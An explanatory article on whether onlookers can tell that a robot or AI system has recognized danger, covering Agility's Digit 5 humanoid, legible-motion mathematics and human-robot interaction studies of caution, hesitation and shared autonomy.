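# Visible Caution in Robots and AI Systems: Can People Tell That a Machine Has Recognized Danger?

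## A robot near danger and what an onlooker can tell

Visible caution is the part of a machine's careful behaviour that people around it can perceive. A factory robot that stops when somebody steps over a painted line seems to show it, and so does a software agent that asks for confirmation before deleting a folder. People near such a machine often need to know whether it has detected a danger, and usually they can judge only by its outward behaviour. Researchers in human-robot interaction have tried many ways of making that behaviour easier to read. In September 2026 a new humanoid robot gave the general press a reason to cover the subject.

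Digit 5 is a robot that the American company Agility Robotics builds for warehouses and factories. It stands 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). Earlier Digits worked behind physical barriers. Agility wants this one to work without them, so it has to cope with people who walk into its path. Its sensors constantly check for people, and when they detect one, the robot steers around the person, stops, or squats. It also signals with light and sound before it moves. Customers can start trials in the first half of 2027.

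The stated purpose of stopping or sitting is to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The company's release, which Pearl (2026) quotes in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, lists "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" as the possible actions. Agility's technology chief has said the choice depends on what kind of human presence the sensors detect. The risk of falling is probably another reason, since a robot that is already sitting has less far to fall. A wheeled robot can cut its motors and stay where it is, but a walking robot has to keep balancing. Losing power mid-step can make it fall, according to Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation*. MIT Technology Review reported that a study group at the engineering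 association IEEE ranks stability as the main safety problem of humanoids.

Journalists instead interpreted the squat as respect or fear. Pearl thought it looked like a display of deep respect for humanity, but allowed that it might not be. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, described a hulking machine that cowers and drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner, and called the sight "oddly reassuring". Both were joking, at least in part. The joke works because frightened or deferential people do make themselves small, and a viewer of the promotional video has only the posture to go on. The journalists added the fear themselves, along with any confidence that the robot had registered the person, though they may well have been right that it had.

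When people call a robot "careful", they often don't distinguish between three things that don't always occur together. *Recognition* is the system's internal state of having detected a hazard and judged it to matter, whether or not there is any outward sign. *Caution* is a change in what the system does because it judges that harm is likely or would be severe. A *display* is anything an observer can perceive that might indicate caution: motion, distance, light, sound or words. If Digit 5 squats because its software has judged a person to be dangerously close, the squat is caution. It is also a display because people can see it, though they can't see the recognition that led to it.

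### From hazard to response

Several steps lie between a danger and a person's response to it. For example, a robot in a family kitchen might be carrying a pan of hot oil from the stove to the sink while a child plays on the floor. The hazard is a child within reach of hot oil. The robot's sensors have to detect the child (detection), and its software has to recognize that a child near hot oil is in serious danger (judgment of severity). The robot then has to change what it does, for example by stopping or taking the long way round the table (changed behaviour), and some of that change has to be perceptible (visible change). A parent in the doorway concludes that the robot has noticed the child (inference) and calls her away (response).

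*See Something, Say Something* (Oza, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies a shorter chain from crisis management (detect, interpret, communicate, mobilize) to a patrol robot that reports hazards. Their "communicate" step includes both the robot's signal and people's understanding of it. Separating the two is useful because people can misread a signal even when the robot gives it exactly as its designers intended.

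Every link can fail. Detection fails if the child is behind the counter, or if the camera captures her but the software classifies her as furniture. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive said the first thing a robot must get right when it meets someone in an aisle is recognizing "a human, not a stone pillar".

A robot can also detect everything in the room and still misjudge what is dangerous. The engineer George Pappas remarks in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto a hand is not. Oza and colleagues tested the same difficulty with a knife. Their simple comparison system rated every knife as highly dangerous, which is right in a public corridor but wrong beside a chopping board. Detection accuracy rose from 70 to 80 percent when a language model also took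 the surroundings into account, in a little over 60 runs with one staged hazard at a time. The language model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the problem than for measuring what robots can do now.

The robot may also judge correctly but have no safe action available. Agility Robotics describes such a case in its own safety history, *Built for the Real World*. An earlier Digit took its safety commands from an external controller, and if communication between the two failed, the robot fell over, creating a new danger. The company later put a safety computer on board and added a controlled stop before the power cuts out. The kitchen equivalent is a robot that notices the child and stops so sharply that the oil spills over the rim.

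Sometimes a robot changes its behaviour in a way nobody can see. Agility's chief executive told McKinsey that a robot near a person should power off parts of itself. That is sensible, but an arm without power looks just like an arm at rest. Someone in the doorway also wouldn't see the robot tighten its grip on the pan handle.

An onlooker can misread a robot's signal even when it is easy to see. The service robot in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) pulses a red light when it has an internal fault, and a similar red light when something blocks its way and it needs help. A passer-by who sees only the light cannot tell whether to call a technician or clear the robot's path.

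Finally, a person can read the robot correctly and respond badly. The parent sees the robot freeze, rightly concludes that it has noticed the child, lunges to pull her away and knocks the pan. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collects 126 hazardous events between people and humanoids. Eighteen were falls onto a person (14.3 percent), eight were startle reactions (6.3 percent) and six were mishaps as a robot stopped or restarted (4.8 percent). Startle reactions typically occurred when a robot started moving abruptly and the person was not paying attention. A 129-kilogram machine that suddenly drops into a squat might well cause one. The events came from research papers, company demonstrations and online videos, so the percentages are not accident rates, but they do show that a protective movement can itself create a risk.

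### Recognized or not, displayed or not

Since an observer sees the display and never the recognition, the kitchen robot can be in any of four situations.

| | The robot displays caution | The robot displays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **It has recognized the danger** | It detects the child, stops two metres short of her and waits until she has moved. | It detects the child, tightens its grip on the pan, stands ready to stop, and walks on at its usual pace. |
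| **It has not recognized the danger** | Its camera has missed the child. It slows down anyway, because its maker set a low speed for every trip with a pan. | Its camera has missed the child, and it walks past her at its usual pace. |

From the doorway, the two robots that walk on at their usual pace look the same, though only one of them would stop if the child reached up. The robot that slows down for every pan is harder to judge. Going slowly with hot oil is a good idea whether or not anyone has noticed a child, but it gives the parent no reason to think that the robot has seen her daughter and will keep clear of her. A parent who thinks so may leave the room. *Performative caution* is a display of this kind, which appears whether or not the system has recognized danger.

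Seeing the robot reach the sink without an accident is only weak evidence that it recognizes children. Suppose that the child reaches for the pan on one trip in 200, that a robot which recognizes children always avoids harm, and that a robot which misses them burns the child every time she reaches. The probability of an uneventful trip is then 0.995 for the robot that misses children and 1 for the robot that recognizes them. One uneventful trip therefore favours the hypothesis that the robot recognizes children by a factor of 1/0.995, or about 1.005. After 100 such trips the factor is 1/0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 1.65. It takes roughly 600 to reach a factor of 20, and the child is at risk throughout. The numbers are invented, but the same difficulty arises wherever a hazard seldom leads to an accident, because most runs would go well even if the robot missed the hazard.

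Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours, but the company kept every Digit in the field behind barriers. Because nobody could walk up to them, those hours are good evidence that the robots can carry bins but almost no evidence that Digit 5 notices people. 智东西 cautions that the new safety functions are still unproven in varied factories and in long, frequent work alongside people.

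Someone could quickly tell the robots apart by staging the dangerous moment with a child-sized dummy that reaches for the pan, or by looking at what each robot's software recorded as it went past, but a visitor to the kitchen can't do either.

### Bystanders, operators and overseers

A *bystander* is a person who happens to be near the robot. Bystanders may have no training and may never have agreed to share the space. They need to know whether the robot has noticed them and where it will go next. *Robots in the City*, a 2026 study of how safe people feel on streets with robots, printed comments from 15 of its 25 Korean-speaking respondents. The comments are anecdotal, but they address what bystanders need to know. A woman in her thirties said she worried about collisions because she could not predict where a humanoid or a delivery robot would move, and that the humanoid made her especially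 uneasy because its purpose was unclear.

The bystander also has little time to react. In about 73 percent of the accidents Wen analysed, two or more warning signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. One typical fall, from the first slip of a foot to the body tipping sideways, took about 1.2 seconds. A display that takes three seconds to understand would come too late to help someone standing where the robot falls.

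An *operator* directs the system and has to decide whether to step in. Agility gives on-site staff a handheld safety pendant, with which a manager can halt a robot at once (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). In *Somatic Safety An Embodied Approach Towards Safe Human Robot Interaction* (2025), a study with dancers, the operator hit the emergency stop when a robot replayed the wrong prerecorded movement and came surprisingly close to a table. Someone who knows which movement is due can spot the wrong one, but a bystander may think it is part of the dance.

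However, operators cannot always watch the robot, since one worker in a meat plant may serve several. To address this, *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025) proposes a light on the cutting robot that changes when the robot detects people. The light is green in normal operation, yellow when somebody approaches, and red when somebody is inside the workspace. It therefore reflects at least the first part of recognizing danger, which is detecting the person. A red light means that the camera has found the worker, but a green light can mean either that the workspace is empty or that the camera has missed someone.

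An *overseer* is responsible for checking that the system is safe, and may be nowhere near it. The overseer can learn little from a single squat and needs records from many runs, showing what the sensors detected, what they missed and how the robot responded. Agility says that it monitors deployed systems for underperformance and for model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. That work can take days or weeks, which is far too slow for a bystander.

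Oza and colleagues built a patrol robot that chooses whom to alert based on the level of risk. It reports low-risk findings only to people nearby, medium-risk findings also to remote responders, and high-risk findings to a coordination system as well. The messages took about 12 seconds on average, including about 9.5 seconds of waiting for AI models in the cloud. That delay is probably acceptable for a remote responder, but it is often too long for someone standing next to the hazard.

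Should robots and other AI systems show caution so that bystanders and overseers can tell that the system has recognized high stakes? That depends on whether people can read the display correctly in the time they have, and on whether the system has actually recognized the stakes when it shows caution.

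## Legible motion and predictable motion

People can learn something from the way any robot moves, even if it has no lights or loudspeaker. Most research on this is about how people infer a robot's goal, such as which of two bottles on a table a robot arm is reaching for. Inferring a goal is easier than telling whether a robot carrying a pan of hot oil has noticed a child. But researchers have worked out the mathematics of goal inference and tested it on hundreds of people, and much of it also applies to hazards.

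*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. *Legible* motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently from only part of the movement. *Predictable* motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects.

In the bottle example, the most predictable movement is a straight reach. But if the bottles are close together, a straight reach for the right-hand bottle looks much like one for the left-hand bottle until the hand is nearly there. An arm that first swings out to the right makes its goal clear early, but someone who already knew the goal would not expect the detour.

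### How an observer might work out the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics in full. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, and they use a cost function C to measure how inefficient a path seems to an observer. In most of their examples, C adds up the squared speed along the path, which favours smooth, straight movements. The path with the lowest C is the most predictable. Each path has a predictability score of exp(−C), which falls quickly as C rises.

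For legibility, suppose that the observer has watched the robot move from its start S to a point Q. The probability that it is heading for goal G is then:

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

- P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before the robot moved.
- C(path so far) is the cost of the movement from S to Q.
- V(Q, G) is the lowest cost at which the robot could still get from Q to G.
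- V(S, G) is the lowest cost at which it could have reached G from the start.
- Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The fraction compares what the trip to G would cost by way of Q with what it would have cost by the best route. The difference between these two costs is the path's *excess* for that goal. A small excess means that the movement makes sense as a way of getting to G, and a large one means that G is a poor explanation. (An exact calculation would add up all the paths the robot might take. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate that sum from the cheapest path alone.)

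Suppose the minimum cost of reaching each bottle from the start is 10, and the observer thinks both are equally likely targets. The arm follows a fairly direct path towards the right-hand bottle. Its motion so far has a cost of 4, and the remaining cost is at least 6.5 to reach the right-hand bottle or 8 to reach the left-hand one. The excess cost is 4 + 6.5 − 10 = 0.5 for the right and 4 + 8 − 10 = 2 for the left. Since exp(−0.5) is about 0.607 and exp(−2) is about 0.135, the probability that the arm is reaching for the right-hand bottle is 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.135), or about 0.82.

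If the arm instead swings out to the right, it uses 4.5 and needs another 6.3 to reach the right-hand bottle or 9 to reach the left-hand one. The excesses are 0.8 and 3.5, and the probability of the right-hand bottle rises to about 0.94. The swing is more legible than the direct path because it is only a slightly worse way of reaching the right-hand bottle but a much worse way of reaching the left-hand one.

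An early clue is more useful than a late one, so the legibility score of a whole path gives more weight to its beginning:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here G* is the robot's actual goal and f(t) is the weight at time t. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. If a reach lasts four seconds and the observer's belief is checked after one, two and three seconds, the weights are 3, 2 and 1. If the direct path gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.82 and 0.95 at those moments, and the exaggerated path gives 0.80, 0.94 and 0.98, the direct path scores about 0.73 and the exaggerated one about 0.88, with most of the gap coming from the one-second check.

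### Do people read motion this way?

Dragan and Srinivasa made videos of two reaches, one that scored better on predictability and one that scored better on legibility. They made both for a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human whose head they cropped out so that the eyes wouldn't reveal the goal. They recruited 432 people online. Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

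The legible reaches helped people guess. They averaged 6.75 on a score that rewards early correct answers, against 5.73 for the predictable reaches and about 2.5 for random guessing. Participants also found the predictable reaches closer to what they had expected, by 0.8 points on average. Both effects were small. The type of reach explained only about 2 percent of the variation in the answers.

For HERB, the supposedly predictable reach matched people's expectations no better than the legible one. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and got five different answers. One person thought the robot's big hand would knock over the other bottle if it went straight. Another expected the robot to be more careful than a human. Both pictured the hand coming round from the right, much as it did in the legible reach. So a detour designed to reveal a goal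 may look like caution to some observers. Because people differ in how they expect a robot to move, there is also no single cost function C to build into it.

*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports a later experiment in which people worked next to a robot instead of watching videos. Teamwork was most effective and fluent with legible motion, less so with predictable motion, and least with purely functional motion, which only has to reach the goal and avoid collisions. The change from functional to predictable motion brought the larger gain, so a robot that just stops surprising people may already provide most of the benefit.

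### Too much exaggeration

The formula is flawed because it does not penalize roundabout paths, though the worked example doesn't show this. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever bottle the observer has in mind, so it cancels out. Only the difference in remaining cost affects the score, and that difference is 1.5 for the direct path and 2.7 for the exaggerated one. A robot that maximizes its legibility score can therefore keep raising it by swinging out further, however strange the movement becomes.

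If the arm exaggerates its motion too much, real observers stop asking which bottle it is going for and start to wonder whether it is broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a ceiling, β, on the total cost of the path. They call the paths below the ceiling a *trust region* because they trust their model of the observer only there. To find a good ceiling, they tested seven values, from one that allowed no exaggeration up to 320, and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off.

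The researchers had expected the main score to fall again, but it didn't. With the highest ceilings, most people stopped the video near the beginning, before the oddest part of the path. So the researchers showed 90 more people the entire first half of the path and asked them to guess the robot's goal. Those who saw the path with β = 40 were more confident and more often right than those who saw the path with β = 320. The β = 320 group was also much more likely to think that the robot was heading for neither object.

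Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, allow for such doubts with an earlier idea, which adds random behaviour to the observer's list of explanations. An aimless arm is about as likely to take one path as another, so random behaviour could have a fixed excess of, say, 3 in the bottle example. The probability of the right-hand bottle is then 0.77 for the direct path and 0.85 for the exaggerated one, so exaggeration still helps. But a wild swing might have an excess of 4 for the right-hand bottle and 10 for the left-hand one. The probability of the right-hand bottle is then above 0.99 under the original formula, but only 0.27 when random behaviour is included, and the observer's best guess is that the arm is moving at random. A robot that stayed absurdly far from a child might likewise look faulty instead of careful.

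### Where the observer stands

The work described so far assumes that the observer has a perfect view. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016) instead calculate the cost of the path as it appears in the flat image a particular person sees. Someone watching from the side hardly notices an arm swinging out to the right, because most of that movement is towards or away from them. The planner therefore raises the arm for this person, since the more distant bottle appears higher in the image.

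They tested this with a simulated arm and collected 278 usable responses. Viewers named the right goal 20 percent of the time when the planner ignored their viewpoint and 44 percent of the time when it took their viewpoint into account. The improvement was large, but more than half the guesses were still wrong, so arm motion alone may not be enough to show the goal from some viewpoints.

The planner also accounts for obstructed views. People can't infer a robot's goal from motion they can't see, so the planner exaggerates the motion where it is visible. In a test with 94 usable responses, a dot crossed an area that was hidden except for one small window. People found the dot's goal easier to read when its path passed the window than when the path was exaggerated in the usual way and missed the window.

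If the robot in the kitchen walks in a curve around the child, a parent looking along its path can easily see the curve, but a parent standing to the side mostly sees the robot keep walking.

Other teams have proposed their own legibility scores, and Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) compared ten of them in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*. They designed eight movements for a real robot arm by hand, so that the movements would not favor any score, and asked 640 people to guess the target after seeing a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of one movement. They then compared each score's ranking of the clips with a ranking by how often people guessed correctly. The correlations were mostly around 0.5 in size, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some were negative because those scores penalized long paths, while people guess better the more of a path they have seen.

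In a second, simulated test with 102 people, the original legibility score from Dragan and her colleagues was higher for a straight movement than for another movement that viewers found clearer. Two movements are too few to reject the score, but the result shows that a robot can do well by its own legibility formula and still be unclear to people. The method that matched human judgments most closely uses guesses collected from people, so it takes as much work as running the experiment.

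### Passing a robot in a hallway

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, asked what people need to know about a robot when they have to walk past it. In their first study, 45 people walked up and down a hallway two metres wide, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a slow robot kept coming the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot. One used its motion to make its destination clear. Another signalled which side it would pass on, but that side was chosen at random beforehand. Two others adapted the side to the person. One of these chose the side the walker seemed less likely to take, and the other, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever side the two were already drifting towards. The fifth signalled nothing.

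| What the robot's motion conveyed | How early the pair settled on a comfortable gap (seconds before closest approach) | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the emerging one (Social Momentum) | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 |
| Passing side, adapted to the walker | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 |
| Passing side, random and fixed | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 |
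| Nothing in particular | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 |

Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing, and on several measures it did worst. In a hallway everyone can see which end a robot is heading for, so making that clearer doesn't help a walker who wants to know whether to go left or right. People who met the robot that signalled its destination complained that it ignored where they were and took the path they were already on.

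The extra second or so under the passing-side versions may not come from communication alone. Those robots also did more of the avoiding, and a robot that gets out of the way creates a comfortable gap whether or not anyone has understood it. The random-side version offers a little evidence that communication contributed. It followed the local habit of passing on one side only about half the time, yet the pair still settled nearly a second earlier than with the robot that signalled nothing. People did not report that they could tell more quickly where any one version was going, so they may have coordinated better without noticing why.

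Pedestrians are often looking at their phones, so Goyal and colleagues add a parameter for inattention, λ, to the formula. The probability of each intention becomes proportional to exp(−cost/λ). When λ is close to zero, the observer is certain that the intention with the lowest cost is the right one. When λ is very large, every intention looks equally likely, and the observer learns nothing from the motion. In the bottle example, dividing each excess by λ = 3 lowers the probability of the right-hand bottle from 0.82 to 0.62 for the direct path, and from 0.94 to 0.71 for the exaggerated one. A distracted observer thus learns less from the exaggerated path than an attentive one learns from the direct path.

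In the second study, 45 new people walked the same hallway while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They met three versions of the robot: Social Momentum, the one that adapted to the walker, and the one that signalled nothing. The pairs again settled on a gap earlier with the legible versions, at 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum and 1.78 seconds with the adaptive version, compared with 0.81 seconds with the one that signalled nothing. Walkers also changed speed less abruptly around Social Momentum than around the version that signalled nothing. But distracted people rated all three robots much the same, and the researchers found no support for their guess that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones.

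The distraction was fairly mild, and about 91 percent of participants answered every question correctly. The robot never moved faster than 0.33 metres per second, roughly a third of the participants' walking speed. It also did not estimate λ for the person in front of it, which Goyal and colleagues leave to future work. The result is encouraging for slow robots in corridors, but it is weaker evidence about someone who looks up from a phone to find a heavy humanoid walking towards them.

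### From "which goal?" to "has it noticed?"

For visible caution, the observer's list of explanations changes. Instead of a right-hand and a left-hand bottle, it contains a robot that has recognized the hazard (R) and a robot that has not (N). Bayes' rule works as before:

P(R | path so far) = P(R) × exp(−excess under R) / [P(R) × exp(−excess under R) + P(N) × exp(−excess under N)]

The two explanations now need different cost functions, because only a robot that has recognized the child would place a high penalty on passing close to her. Both the formula and the parent in the doorway therefore need a model of how the robot would move if it had *not* noticed her. Someone who has never seen this robot carry a pan through an empty kitchen has little to compare its behaviour with.

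Suppose the parent starts undecided, with a probability of 0.5 that the robot has recognized the child, and the robot curves around the child. The curve has an excess of 2 if the robot missed the child (N), because it wastes effort, and 0 if the robot recognized the child (R), because it is then the best available route. The parent's probability of recognition rises to 0.88. If the robot walks straight past the child instead, the excess might be 0 under N and 1.5 under R, and the probability falls to 0.18.

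Caution can be performative, as when the manufacturer programs a wide route for every trip with a pan. The curve then has an excess of 0 under both explanations, so the probability stays at 0.5. A parent who doesn't know about the programming will still arrive at 0.88.

The formal tools for this already exist. In the framework of Lepers and colleagues, the observer can try to infer any hidden feature of the situation, including one that changes during the movement. This suits recognition, since a robot may be halfway across the kitchen before it notices the child. The earlier *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018) used motion to show what a robot was trying to do and why it couldn't. People identified the goal and the cause better than when the robot just repeated the failing action. Similar methods can also hide a robot's purpose. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*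 (2026) describes planning research in which a robot informs friendly observers and misleads hostile ones.

A designer has to decide what the motion should make legible, because showing the robot's goal can conflict with showing caution around a hazard. When Dragan and Srinivasa put an obstacle into one of their simulated scenes, the planner moved the path much closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, to make the goal clearer. In the kitchen, a robot that exaggerates its turn towards the sink could pass closer to the child.

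Robots often don't need to exaggerate their motion to make it legible. Goyal and colleagues point out that motion is both legible and predictable when the efficient way of pursuing the robot's real intention would make little sense for any other. Ordinary careful motion is therefore legible as a response to a hazard when a robot that had missed the hazard would almost never move that way. For example, a robot that stops in the middle of a clear floor, two metres from a child, has few other reasons to stop there, while one that slows down beside the sink may only be arriving at its destination. Pauses are harder to interpret, since a robot can also pause because it is stuck or still computing.

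Pedestrians make this kind of judgment about cars every day. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) found that their main cue is the car's motion, and that most pedestrians' claim to make eye contact with the driver before crossing is largely untrue. Gentle, early braking makes people comfortable and quick to cross, according to research reviewed in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Early braking also helps them understand sooner what the car will do. On an open road with one pedestrian, a car has little reason to brake early unless it has detected that person, whereas it would brake for a red light anyway.

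Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues (2019) ran the experiment closest to the question of noticing, described in *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality*. They had 22 people cross a virtual street in front of cars that moved in 15 different patterns, and asked after each attempt whether the car had reacted to them. They concluded that pedestrians may treat a car's motion as a sign of its intentions and not just judge its speed and distance. But the cars that appeared to yield were following a preset curve, slowing from 20 to 3 kilometres per hour in three seconds whatever the pedestrian did, so anyone who felt noticed by one was mistaken.

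### A robot that shows what it has understood

The nearest existing step towards legible recognition comes from robot arms that people with motor impairments steer with a joystick. In this arrangement, called *shared autonomy*, the software guesses which object the user wants and helps move the arm towards it. The user can't see the guess, and if two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the arm's motion doesn't show which one the software has chosen. The user therefore keeps steering even when the guess is correct.

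Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, made the arm's motion reveal the guess. At each moment the software compares how likely a candidate movement would be if the user wanted the object it has inferred with how likely it would be for the most confusable alternative:

legibility of a movement = log π(movement | inferred object) − log π(movement | most confusable object)

Here π is a model of how a person heading for a given object would steer. The score is zero when the movement fits both objects equally well, and it grows as the movement becomes more distinctive. The robot weighs this score against progress towards the object. Because it scores each movement rather than a whole path, the robot can keep up with a user who changes direction.

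In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets. Halfway through each run, the program paused and asked, "Did the robot understand your intention?" People answered yes in 38 percent of runs with ordinary assistance, 96 percent with moderately legible assistance and 99 percent with highly legible assistance. Their accuracy in naming the target the robot had inferred rose from 54 percent, close to chance, to the same 96 and 99 percent. A few participants found the highly legible assistance too pushy, and on average people rated collaboration no better with it than with the moderately legible assistance.

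Fifteen other people then used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes eight centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their steering effort by 27 percent but made the task 12 percent slower, increasing the time from 9.9 seconds to 11.1. That is probably a good trade for someone who tires easily. The extra second matters more when a robot is carrying hot oil, because the child is in danger for as long as the pan is near her.

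Liu and colleagues' study is the closest match to visible caution because people were judging what the robot had understood about their situation. Unlike a bystander, though, each user knew which object they wanted and could tell at once if the robot had got it wrong. Liu and colleagues did not test cases in which the robot was confident but mistaken, and they warn that clear, forceful motion could make a wrong guess harder for the user to ignore.

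Failing to notice a hazard is the most dangerous mistake, and it is harder to see than misreading a user. A robot that misreads its user still reveals its guess through its motion, while a robot that misses a child just keeps walking. A parent has to infer the mistake from the lack of a detour, which works only if the robot almost always detours when it notices the child. Suppose it notices the child on 90 percent of trips and never makes the detour otherwise. If it detours on only 60 percent of the trips on which it notices her, there is still about a 78 percent chance that a robot walking straight on has noticed her. If it detours on 98 percent of them, that chance drops to about 15 percent, and the parent should step in.

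## Caution, hesitation and incompetence in the way a robot moves

Suppose a robot carrying a bowl of soup to the dining table slows down halfway across the room. It may be acting cautiously because it has detected that the soup is hot enough to scald someone. It may have lost track of the table, or one of its motors may be failing. The people at the table should keep their hands clear of hot soup, give directions to a lost robot, and take the bowl from a robot that is about to drop it. Someone who mistakes a failing motor for caution will stay seated instead of taking the bowl.

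Caution, doubt and fault can overlap. A robot that can't tell whether a shape on the floor is a toddler or a cushion has good reason to slow down, and its slowness reflects both doubt and caution. But a robot can also slow down because it is certain about a hazard, and onlookers who take every slow movement for doubt will misjudge it.

### What a pause does to a robot's reputation

In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2017), Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept a robot arm on the same path and changed only its timing. The arm carried a cup from a table to a point where a person could take it. The researchers made 20 versions by combining two overall speeds, five patterns of speeding up and slowing down, and a pause or no pause. Online, 61 people each watched eight versions, described the robot in their own words and guessed what was in the cup.

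Many people called the robot careful, cautious, deliberate, calculated, hesitant or indecisive. Zhou and colleagues sorted these words into two groups. Words like "deliberate" suggest a robot with little confidence but plenty of ability, while words like "hesitant" suggest that it lacks both. Together, the two groups were more common than any other kind of description, but the researchers warn that the exact split between them is hard to determine. But a deliberate robot may not lack confidence, just as a waiter who walks slowly with a full tray may be sure of himself.

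In the next experiment, 40 people watched four versions (fast or slow, with or without a pause) and rated them on seven-point scales. Each F value below is the ratio of the variation explained by a change in timing to the unexplained variation, so a larger F means a clearer effect.

| What people rated | Effect of a pause | Effect of higher speed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Lower (F = 45.60, p < 0.0001) | Higher (F = 10.79, p = 0.0013) |
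| Competence | Lower (F = 65.81, p < 0.0001) | No significant effect |
| Naturalness | Lower (F = 68.01, p < 0.0001) | No significant effect |
| Disposition | More negative (F = 24.08, p < 0.0001) | No significant effect |
| Weight of the cup | No significant effect | Lighter (F = 19.97, p < 0.0001) |

A slow arm seemed less confident than a faster one but about as competent, whereas an arm that paused seemed both less confident and less competent. Lateness can't explain the difference, because trips with a pause took no longer overall than trips without one. Designers who want a robot to look careful but still capable should probably make it slow down smoothly rather than stop and start.

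Forty more people rated the patterns of changing speed. The more often the arm changed speed, the less competent and confident it seemed. The best-rated pattern started fast and ended slow. People often remarked that the arm was slowing down to hand over the object more smoothly, so they seem to have accepted slowness when they could see a purpose for it.

Most people guessed that the cup held water or was empty, and few mentioned a hot drink. In the rating experiment, slow movement made the cup seem heavier. Diners who watch a robot carry soup slowly may therefore think the bowl is full without suspecting that the soup could burn them.

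### Why a pause looks like doubt

Zhou and colleagues also proposed a mathematical explanation. In their model, the observer assumes that the robot gathers information as it moves, and that it sees better when it is slow or still. A robot that already knows enough has little reason to pause. The observer expects it to choose a timing with a low cost:

C = kT + 1/τ_f, where τ_f = τ₀ + Σ Δt × τ_obs / (1 + r|v|)

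- T is the duration of the trip, and k is how much the robot's time matters.
- τ₀ is the precision of the robot's knowledge at the start, so a high τ₀ means high confidence.
- τ_f is the precision of its knowledge at the end.
- Δt is the length of each short step in the movement, and |v| is the speed during that step.
- τ_obs is the precision the robot gains per second when it stands still, and r sets how quickly that gain shrinks with speed.

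For example, let τ₀ be 1 for a confident robot and 0.5 for a doubtful one. A smooth trip takes four seconds and adds 0.5 to the robot's precision, while a trip with a pause takes five seconds and adds 2. If k is 0.45, the confident robot's cost C is 1.8 + 1/1.5, or about 2.47, for the smooth trip and 2.25 + 1/3, or about 2.58, for the trip with a pause. Pausing lowers the doubtful robot's cost from 2.80 to 2.65. The probability of each timing is proportional to exp(−λC), so if λ is 10 and these are the only two timings, the confident robot pauses 24 percent of the time and the doubtful one 82 percent. An observer who initially considered confidence and doubt equally likely would put the probability of doubt at about 0.78 after seeing a pause.

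The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's average confidence ratings across eight timings. When the researchers fitted the same model to random data, the correlation averaged only 0.3, so flexible parameters alone don't explain the good fit. However, the researchers chose the parameters using the same ratings the model had to match, so the model still needs testing on new movements.

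In this model, the robot pauses only when it lacks information. To represent caution, the cost function would need another term that penalizes speed according to how much harm a spill would do. An observer could not then tell from timing alone whether a slow robot knew little or knew that the soup was dangerous.

### Hesitation between two people, or a person and a robot

*Hesitation* means pauses, slowing or retreats that observers read as uncertainty or yielding. It is often useful between people. When two colleagues reach for the same stapler, one usually holds back and lets the other go first.

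Moon (2012), in *What should a robot do?*, recorded human hesitations and extracted their characteristic pattern of acceleration, the *Acceleration-based Hesitation Profile*. A robot can follow the profile in real time when it and a person reach for the same object. A pilot experiment and six online surveys first showed that people see hesitation in robot movements copied from human ones. Later studies found that observers and people who shared a task with the robot also saw hesitation in movements based on the profile. But compared with the abrupt stops typical of industrial robots, these movements made no significant difference to people's opinion of the robot or to the team's performance.

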